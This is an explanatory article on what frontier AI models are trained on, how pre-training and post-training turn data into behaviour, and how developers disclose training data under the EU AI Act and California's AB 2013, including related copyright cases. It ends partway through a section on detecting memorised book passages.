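# What frontier AI models are trained on, and how the data shapes their behaviour

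## How training data becomes model behaviour

Training data is the text, images, audio and other material that a company uses to build an AI model. For frontier models, the most capable systems, it includes trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code, forum threads, conversations with users and text generated by other AI models. Anyone can download some of this material, but a few companies hold other parts, including posts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. The data shapes the information a model can provide, how it writes and many of its faults. A model's answers also depend on text it receives after training, so explaining an answer by its data requires knowing how that data reached the model.

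### Tokens and prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Software picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a whole answer.

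The units are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Other languages often need more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a German title of 12 words. Developers also use tokens to measure the corpus, which is all the material they train a model on.

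The model itself is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations are its weights. Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training means setting the weights, and the first and largest stage of it is pre-training. A program feeds the model text from the corpus, compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that really comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly so that the real token becomes more probable. The quantity that these adjustments reduce is the loss, which Jurafsky and Martin write in a form equivalent to this:

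L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ), with the sum running from t = 1 to T

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the T positions in the passage. If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.5, and training pushes harder to raise that word's probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

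The training formula counts every token equally, regardless of the text's truth, authorship or tone, so a source affects the weights more when it supplies more tokens or when the developer repeats it. Models learn facts and prejudices by the same mechanism. A model that learns to finish "The square root of 4 is" with "2" may learn just as readily, from enough examples, to finish "The professor said that" with "he".

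A model also learns about people by learning to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that continuing a forum thread well requires some representation of the participants' goals, temper and style. They call these learned characters personas, and argue that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even partly right, a model trained on many quarrelsome posts learns quarrelsome characters as well as any facts the posts contain.

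Plain statements in training data can also change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training text contained no demonstrations of this behaviour.

### Training after the first stage

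Many developers now add a phase of midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pre-training and the final tuning, usually on more specialised text such as code and mathematics. Pre-training still uses far more data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training, then 100 billion in midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

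Continual pre-training trains an existing model on new text, using the same next-token loss as the original pre-training. Developers use it to bring a model up to date or to teach it a new field or language, since training a new model from scratch costs far more. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which updates on the new text overwrite what the model had learned. *When to Review* (2026) describes the usual remedy, replay, which mixes old examples with the new.

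Models vary a good deal in how much they gain and lose from continued training on newer data. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued the training of six open models on educational web pages collected after each model's original cutoff date, then asked questions drawn from daily news. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 points. Llama 3.2 1B had a net loss of 1.1 points. Five of the six models also improved overall on questions about earlier events. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new data repeating much of the old, since 60 to 70% of the web addresses in the crawl had appeared in earlier crawls. A stream of only new posts from one platform would lack that repetition, so a developer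 who trained on it would probably have to add older text.

Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the tokens of the response. Jurafsky and Martin say these datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

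Next, developers train the assistant on preferences. People, or another AI model, compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. In the method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) surveys, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then adjust the assistant to get higher scores. The preferred response may still be a bad answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair of replies to someone who asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred reply is a false claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies, and the rejected reply is just "Yes".

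The last stage is reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The model attempts problems that software can check, such as sums, programs or instructions about format, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difference from fine-tuning is that reinforcement learning updates the model from its own output instead of having it imitate examples from experts. A list of documents in the corpus would therefore reveal little about this stage, for which the developer supplies tasks and grading rules.

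*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes a model's knowledge to pre-training, its form to fine-tuning, its taste to preferences, and its judgment to reinforcement learning. The evidence only partly supports the similar view, held by many researchers, that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model how to present what it has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six models before and after post-training on telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Simple classifiers using the models' internal states separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a different task, judging the truth of negated sentences, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In both cases the information was already inside the model, and post-training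 changed how the model reached its answer.

Laubrock also tested how little data this takes. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages, but made the answers on chat messages the reverse of the correct ones. Correct examples from one kind of text can therefore worsen a model's answers on another.

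Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only draws out existing ones, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The order of the training stages may explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model expanded what it could solve in school mathematics, whereas the same method applied after fine-tuning sharpened abilities the model already had. Later stages also do not reliably remove quirks learned in earlier ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks quirks that a model called Tülu 3 picked up from its fine-tuning examples. Over the two later stages, some grew and others shrank in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

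### The kinds of source

The fullest official list of sources comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the form on which developers must describe their training data under the EU's AI Act. With platform posts set apart, the kinds are these:

- Public datasets: collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download, such as the web snapshots of the non-profit Common Crawl.
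- The developer's own crawls: pages that the developer, or a contractor, copies from websites with automated software.
- Licensed archives: material that the developer uses under a commercial agreement with the rightsholders or their representatives.
- Private third-party data: non-public collections that come from data intermediaries or database owners without such an agreement.
- Platform posts: public content that users put on a social network or forum, held by the company that runs it.
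- User data: conversations, ratings and work records from people who use the developer's AI products or other services.
- Commissioned expert work: answers, labels and graded tasks that the developer pays people to produce.
- Synthetic data: training material that AI models write, including answers from one model that another learns to imitate.

Social media posts have no heading of their own on the Commission's form. A developer that owns a social network would enter its posts as user data, one that scraped the network would enter them as crawled data, and one that paid for access would enter them as licensed data. Public datasets may also contain posts that go unnoticed. The Commission does not require developers to give the exact mix of sources. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

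### Four routes from a post to an answer

Suppose someone writes on a social network: "Pickle juice descales a kettle better than the £9 stuff. Anyone who says otherwise is selling something." The post contains a household tip, contempt for anyone who disagrees, and a general suspicion of shops. Months later, a stranger asks an AI assistant how to clean a kettle.

The post may have been in the pre-training corpus. If so, it will have barely changed the weights, because it is only about two dozen tokens among several trillion. Ten thousand posts with the same tip, or the same sneering tone, would have a much larger effect, and the assistant may then recommend pickle juice without any record of where the idea came from. Continual pre-training works the same way on a smaller body of text, in which each post makes up a larger share.

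The post could also influence the model during post-training. A contractor might tidy it into a sample answer to the question "How do I descale a kettle?" Because the post-training dataset is so small, each example counts for much more than in pretraining, and this one would teach a way of replying as well as the tip itself. The post could instead serve as the rejected half of a preference pair, with a politer version as the chosen half. Training would then push the assistant away from the post's sneering tone.

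A model can use retrieved text without being trained on it. When the assistant calls a search tool and the tool returns a post, software adds the post to the model's input along with the question. The model can then repeat a tip from the post even if its training data ended years before anyone wrote it. The Commission's form does not require such material to be included unless the model actively learns from it, though the Commission accepts that the material may significantly influence the output.

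The remaining route is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of whatever the user types. Suppose the developer tells the assistant to be blunt and to match the tone of the network's users. The answer may come out sneering even though the kettle post is not in the model's input, because the instruction makes probable a style that the model learned from many such posts in pre-training. Prompts can have a large effect. Marks and colleagues recall early work in which researchers got helpful behaviour out of a model by showing it fourteen sample conversations before each request. But a prompt can only produce behaviour that the weights already make possible, so the sneer has two causes, the instruction and the pre-training data.

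Pre-training and post-training change the weights, and their effects last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Retrieval and the system prompt change only the text that the model reads, and Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model learns from that text is lost when the conversation ends. The system prompt's effects still look permanent, because software puts the same prompt at the start of every new conversation until someone edits it. And if the developer keeps the kettle conversation and later trains on it as user data, the retrieved post also affects the weights.

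### Closed and open models

Outsiders can test these routes only as far as developers let them. The developer of a closed model publishes neither the weights nor the training data, and people use the model through an app or a paid API. An open-weight model comes with its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, inspect it and train it further. An open-data model also comes with its training data. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 with its data, its code and saved copies of the model from every stage of training. The developers of Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, did not publish the version from before post-training, so outsiders cannot compare it with the final model.

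The most direct way to test a source's effect is an ablation, which means training the same model with and without that source and comparing the results. This requires at least two training runs and control of the corpus, so only the developers of a closed model can do it for that model. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model used up to 1,024 specialised chips for about 56 days, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Repeating that for 25 corpora would cost nearly $70 million. *DataDecide* (2025) did compare 25 corpora, but with models of between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens of text.

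Small training runs can give misleading results about which data is better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, could change which data looked better. It proposes using much smaller learning rates. In *DataDecide*, small models predicted the best corpus for some knowledge tests with fairly little compute, but results on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict at every model size tried. This limit is especially relevant to social-media text. A single ablation on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model, and even weaker evidence about how that model handles people.

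## What developers disclose about their training data

Two laws now require developers of closed models to publish information about their training data. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training content for every new general-purpose model on the EU market. California has required a shorter statement since 1 January 2026. The companies write these documents themselves, and outsiders cannot check them against the data. The documents are still the best place to start, because a developer that names a source in a legal filing would struggle to deny using it later.

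### The EU form, field by field

All developers, including those that release open-weight models, fill in the same form. For models already on the market when the duty began, they have until August 2027. In the first part, the developer identifies the model and any earlier model that it modified. A summary for a fine-tuned model only has to cover the added data, so a reader may have to go back through several summaries to find the one that describes the original corpus. The developer also gives the date of its newest data and states whether training continues after that date.

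Next, the developer ticks a size band for each medium. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video divide at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The developer measures the data after filtering it and before training on it, and may leave out datasets that keep changing.

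The second part covers the sources, and the European Commission requires more detail about public datasets than about private ones, which outsiders are less able to see. The developer must name every "large" public dataset, defined as one that exceeds 3% of all the public datasets it used in that medium. If public datasets supplied 10 trillion tokens of text, a collection of 290 billion tokens could go unnamed. For licensed archives, the developer only ticks yes or no and marks the media involved, because the Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know what they signed. The developer has to name other private datasets only if the public already knows of them.

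For its own crawls, the developer gives the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the period of collection and the kinds of website. It also lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they supplied. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Under user data, the developer says whether it trained on users' conversations with the AI model and, separately, on data from its other products, including any email service or social network. Under synthetic data, it names the AI models on the market whose output it trained on, and describes any that are not on the market. The last heading covers any other data, such as scanned books and labels written by paid workers.

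The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The developer describes in general terms its measures for removing illegal content, such as blocklists, keywords or classifiers (programs that sort material into categories). The Commission specifically mentions child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, but developers do not have to report how much they removed.

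Developers must cover data from every stage of training in their disclosures, but they don't have to state which sources they used at each stage. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour, because each example has more influence in post-training than in pre-training.

### Five summaries compared

Five of the published summaries describe leading closed models: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026); Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5; xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers the fine-tuned Grok 4.6; Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark; and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

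| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Muse Spark | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | Google |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; untitled datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | None | None, but lists public Instagram and Facebook posts here | None |
| Crawl dates | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 | Up to June 2026 | Only a knowledge cutoff, January 2025 |
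| Licensed and other private data | "Other" for licences; yes for other private data | Yes for both | Yes for both | Yes for both | Private data on education, science and mathematics |
| Platform posts | No network named | No network named | X posts, images and videos | Public Instagram and Facebook posts | No network named |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions; staff use of internal models | Grok conversations; Cursor workflow data | AI conversations; Facebook and Instagram data | Data from Google products, including Gemini chats |
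| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed models | From unnamed language, vision and speech models | From Grok 4.3 and unnamed models | From unnamed models | From the Gemini 3 family and internal models |

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all report text data in the top band, which has no upper limit and so cannot be used to rank their models. Llama 3.1 405B's 15 trillion training tokens would fall into it, as would a corpus ten times larger. The middle band is hardly more informative, because its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. The bands also don't account for repetition. A source used four times in training would normally count once, because the data is measured before training. One critique of the template, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, objects to these broad ranges and calls for precise figures on the size, composition and origin of datasets.

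Only xAI and Meta name posts from their own networks, and they do so in different places, so anyone looking for platform posts has to read every heading. xAI mentions X posts in its general description of the text and lists X again among the sites it crawled. Meta lists public Instagram and Facebook posts as a public dataset, although the Commission reserves that heading for third parties' collections. Meta also mentions both networks under user data.

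If a developer doesn't name a source, that is only weak evidence that it didn't train on it. OpenAI says it crawled "community" sites but doesn't identify any. Google owns YouTube and reports training on performances and video clips, but doesn't mention YouTube. Any of these models could also have been trained on Reddit or X posts from a public web archive.

Companies can also revise their wording within weeks. The first version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, listed only "social media posts" and mentioned X once, in a sentence about users who had opted out. The version of 12 August names X repeatedly and discloses that the further training behind Grok 4.6 used anonymised records from Cursor, an AI coding tool. Developers rarely link a particular source to a particular stage of training, as xAI does here.

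Some of the wording is too standard to be informative. OpenAI and xAI describe the languages in their corpora with the same sentence, which begins "Multilingual, with strong English coverage". xAI's July description of the domains it had crawled uses nearly the same categories, in nearly the same order, as OpenAI's later description for GPT-6 Astra.

The entries on public datasets look incomplete under the 3% rule. OpenAI names Common Crawl for text, but none of the public image, audio and video datasets it reports using. That satisfies the rule only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets in each of those media, because with 33 or fewer, at least one must exceed 3% of the total. The same arithmetic applies to xAI and Google, which name no public datasets. Anthropic names GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and datasets, but not the datasets it took from them.

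Anthropic is the only one of the five to report "acquired physical texts", which it lists under the last source heading. It gives no titles or quantity, so readers can't tell whether printed material makes up a large share of the corpus.

OpenAI answers "no" to training on conversations with the model but "yes" to training on data from its other products, which it identifies as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The answers are consistent if "the model" means only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release. A reader who saw only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had used no conversations. On licensing, where the form offers only "yes" or "no", OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and explained there that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives.

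Google gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 instead of crawl dates. A cutoff shows roughly where a model's knowledge of events ends, but not when data collection began. Google uses the same summary for eight named models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and says it may update models after the cutoff, so the date is a poor guide for the later models in the family.

The entries on synthetic data are more useful for tracing behaviour. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 there, so an investigator who finds an unusual behaviour in GPT-6 Astra can check whether those models show it too. Anthropic and Meta name no models in their entries, so their summaries don't identify any models to check.

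On illegal content, Google says it filters out material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. OpenAI lists hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal files. xAI lists filtering, keyword rules and classifiers, but does not mention child sexual abuse material. None of the five gives figures for what it removed, so readers cannot tell from the summaries whether the filters worked.

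### The Dublin assessment

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has graded most of the summaries it has found. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divide the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the score by the question's importance, and a second person verifies the result. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, while those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade, which is meant to reflect whether a rightsholder or other affected person could act on the information.

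The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the public learns about the corpus. The average excludes questions that do not apply. An image model from the company Bria AI scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, about which the form requires very little. The weights also depend on the evaluators' judgment. Even so, the gaps can be large. The Swiss model Apertus scored 93% and 97%, while a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In that document, Microsoft answered a question about public datasets by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

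When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found only these and two other documents, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none by March, when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) appeared in Tech Policy Press. The law requires developers to publish a summary by the day a model goes on the EU market. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on that market in November 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 2 July 2026.

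By early December 2026 the count had risen to 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running list of results. The best grades went mostly to developers that publish their training data as well as their models. Models from the French company Pleias got an A or A+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Apertus got an A and an A+. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, Grok 4.5 a C for both, and Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each a C and a D+. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 got a C+ and a D+, and the evaluators had not yet graded the summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

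The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it believes lack a required summary, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this list preliminary, and whether some entries belong on it depends on how many models one summary may cover. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appears to be on the list, although Google names it in the Gemini 3 Pro summary. The Commission allows models to share a summary only when the content of each model's summary would be identical, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would be.

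The most important omission is the list of domains each developer crawled. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the 39 summaries found when enforcement began in August included one. It gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments. Anthropic's summary does not show whether Reddit was among the sites crawled. Most developers that named Common Crawl also did not say which of its dated snapshots they had used, so nobody can look up the pages.

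The instruction in the field is to list the top 10% of domains, and the European Commission tells rightsholders in its *General FAQ* that they will receive this list. On that reading, categories such as "document sharing sites" are not an adequate answer. Developers might defend the missing lists by pointing out that the field's heading refers to a "summary" of the most relevant domains, and that the Commission elsewhere describes the entry as a summary in narrative form.

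The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can request corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is now investigating compliance. The office checks whether developers completed the form properly, but does not look for particular works in the data. A rightsholder whose site is missing from a summary can ask the developer directly, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

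### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 applies to any generative AI system, free or paid, that a developer has released to Californians since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the system's datasets on its website, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use. It has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

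The summary has twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary
- the types of data point
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
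- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

As written, the first topic goes further than the EU form, which does not require developers to name the owners of licensed data, but the statements developers publish are very short. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, without naming a dataset or an owner. It gives the quantity as "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that some of the data may be under copyright. It says it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates the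 crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from March 2013. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI does not explain it in either document.

The law sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, an analysis for the state legislature identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. A lawsuit by xAI may help settle how much detail the state could demand that way.

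### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In the complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". Publication would destroy that value. xAI therefore regards the law as a taking of property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It has since added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. There is something to this, since finding out which data works is expensive, and a competitor that learned the answer could skip many of the experiments.

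California replies that it wants only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted much of this argument in early March 2026, when he refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

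xAI's own conduct in Europe also weakens its objection to a general description. While its appeal was pending, the company published there that it trains on X posts, licensed text and images, and Cursor records. But its EU summaries do not identify the licensors, the datasets or most of the websites, so they are no proof that a detailed answer would be harmless.

The other main dispute is about compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply stricter or looser tests depending on the speech. xAI wants the strictest test, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. The company argues that the only interest the state gave in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", and that this is not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law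 unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California wants the loosest test, which courts apply to factual statements about a product. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between products.

According to extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test, asking whether the law directly advances a substantial government interest without being more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

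Several groups have since backed the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for the looser test because accurate information about AI systems helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. A group of AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions the model has already seen in training (benchmark contamination). Their brief appears in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's reasoning would threaten other AI transparency laws in California and New York, and could also affect disclosure rules well outside AI. It also notes that AB 2013 does not require developers to report on bias, although California argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases come from.

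A statement as general as OpenAI's reveals no obvious secret, but it covers every OpenAI system at once, so it cannot help anyone choose between two of them. If California required enough detail for a comparison, the summaries would be more useful to consumers, but xAI's trade-secret objection would be stronger. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The court is considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and the duty to publish remains in force until it rules.

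## Finding out what the disclosures leave out

The official summaries name few books, websites or platforms, so anyone who wants to know whether a developer used a particular source needs other evidence. Court records and news reports are the place to start, because they take little effort to read and sometimes contain the company's own documents. An investigator can then test whether the model reproduces long passages of a text or predicts the text unusually well.

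### Court records

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, discovery produced an unusually detailed account of the company's books. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists what the company collected. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books, and that June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen. In 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Both sites are shadow libraries, which share copyrighted books without permission. From 2024 Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, which its contractors cut up and scanned. These may be the "acquired physical texts"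 in its EU summary.

The order also shows that Anthropic did not necessarily train on every book it held. Its engineers picked subsets of the library for "data mixes", trained models on them, and compared the effects of using more, fewer or different books. Two subsets of the scanned books, each only a fraction of the scanned collection, went into the mixes for two models. The figure of seven million pirated copies is therefore an upper limit on how many Anthropic trained on.

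Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. It said it had not used the specific digital copies covered by the settlement to train its commercially released models, according to a Washington Post report cited in *68 posts tagged “training-data”* (Willison, 2026). This statement does not rule out training unreleased models on those copies, or released models on other copies of the same books.

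Meta has faced similar suits. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training of Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the authors had no evidence of harm to their market, according to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. The fair use defence helps investigators because a company that argues its copying was lawful usually has to admit that it copied.

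Getting a complete list is harder. Meta told the plaintiffs in one case that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The remark is a reason not to assume that a list is complete just because a company compiled it for a court, though it is not a finding that Meta left anything out.

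In October a magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered Meta to name everyone who approved its downloads from LibGen and Anna's Archive, another shadow library. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data deleted in July 2023, and what it did with works it downloaded but never used in training. The plaintiffs will see the answers, but the public may not. In the same order, Hixson told the plaintiffs to destroy unredacted copies of a licence between Meta and Fox Corp. that they had received by mistake. The first of these cases to reach a jury could make more public, and Chhabria has set that trial for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

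Discovery is also much less useful against companies that are not being sued. The plaintiffs in three of the Meta cases asked for evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about torrenting (file-sharing downloads) and licensing, but a magistrate judge denied the request, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports. Court evidence also arrives late. The public learned in 2025 what Anthropic had downloaded in 2021 and 2022, and by then the company had released eight versions of Claude.

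The cases over Grok are at an earlier stage, and so far they consist of allegations. Two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits in November 2026, claiming that Grok's developers pirated their books for training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. On 7 December the New York Times sued xAI, which had been renamed SpaceXSI in October. The newspaper claims that the company used millions of its articles, according to Reuters' *New York Times sues Musk’s SpaceXSI for copyright infringement over AI training* (2026). As evidence that the copying was deliberate, it quotes Elon Musk's 2023 remark that "These AIs are all trained on copyrighted data. Obviously", though the remark does not identify any source.

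The New York Times also alleges that Grok can reproduce its articles word for word. According to *The New York Times sues Musk’s SpaceXSI over Grok’s AI training* (Stanciuc, 2026), the newspaper separately objects to a feature that copies articles from the web while Grok is answering. Because this form of retrieval may supply the text when web search is on, only word-for-word reproduction with search off is good evidence that Grok was trained on an article.

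### A tracked shipment of books

Reporters can sometimes find out about data that no court has examined. In 2026, booksellers noticed large orders from anonymous buyers who did not haggle. One seller, who had received an order for about 1,000 books, agreed to hide a tracking device in one of them for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*. According to GeekWire, the book flew from California to Milwaukee, spent two weeks in a Wisconsin warehouse, and ended up at an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Workers there said they cut the bindings off books and scan the pages.

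The device proves where the book went, and the workers' accounts are good evidence of scanning. The purpose is less certain. Amazon said only that it buys books to improve its products and services. GeekWire thinks AI training is the likely explanation, partly because Amazon's older book-preview service uses files from publishers and doesn't need second-hand copies. There is a market for books as training data. Fortune (2026) cites a report that ISBNdb, a company that keeps records of book numbers, advertised bulk orders of up to a million books for "LLM training needs". But the reporting doesn't link the Las Vegas scans to a particular model.

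### When a model reproduces a long passage

Models mostly learn general patterns from text, but they also memorise some passages, storing them in their weights closely enough to reproduce them. If a model produces several hundred consecutive words of a novel without using search, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so its developer must have trained it on that passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of those tokens in turn:

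p = p(w₅₁ | w₁, …, w₅₀) × p(w₅₂ | w₁, …, w₅₁) × … × p(w₁₀₀ | w₁, …, w₉₉)

The product shrinks fast as tokens are added, so a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Models rarely assign such high probabilities to ordinary prose that was not in their training data.

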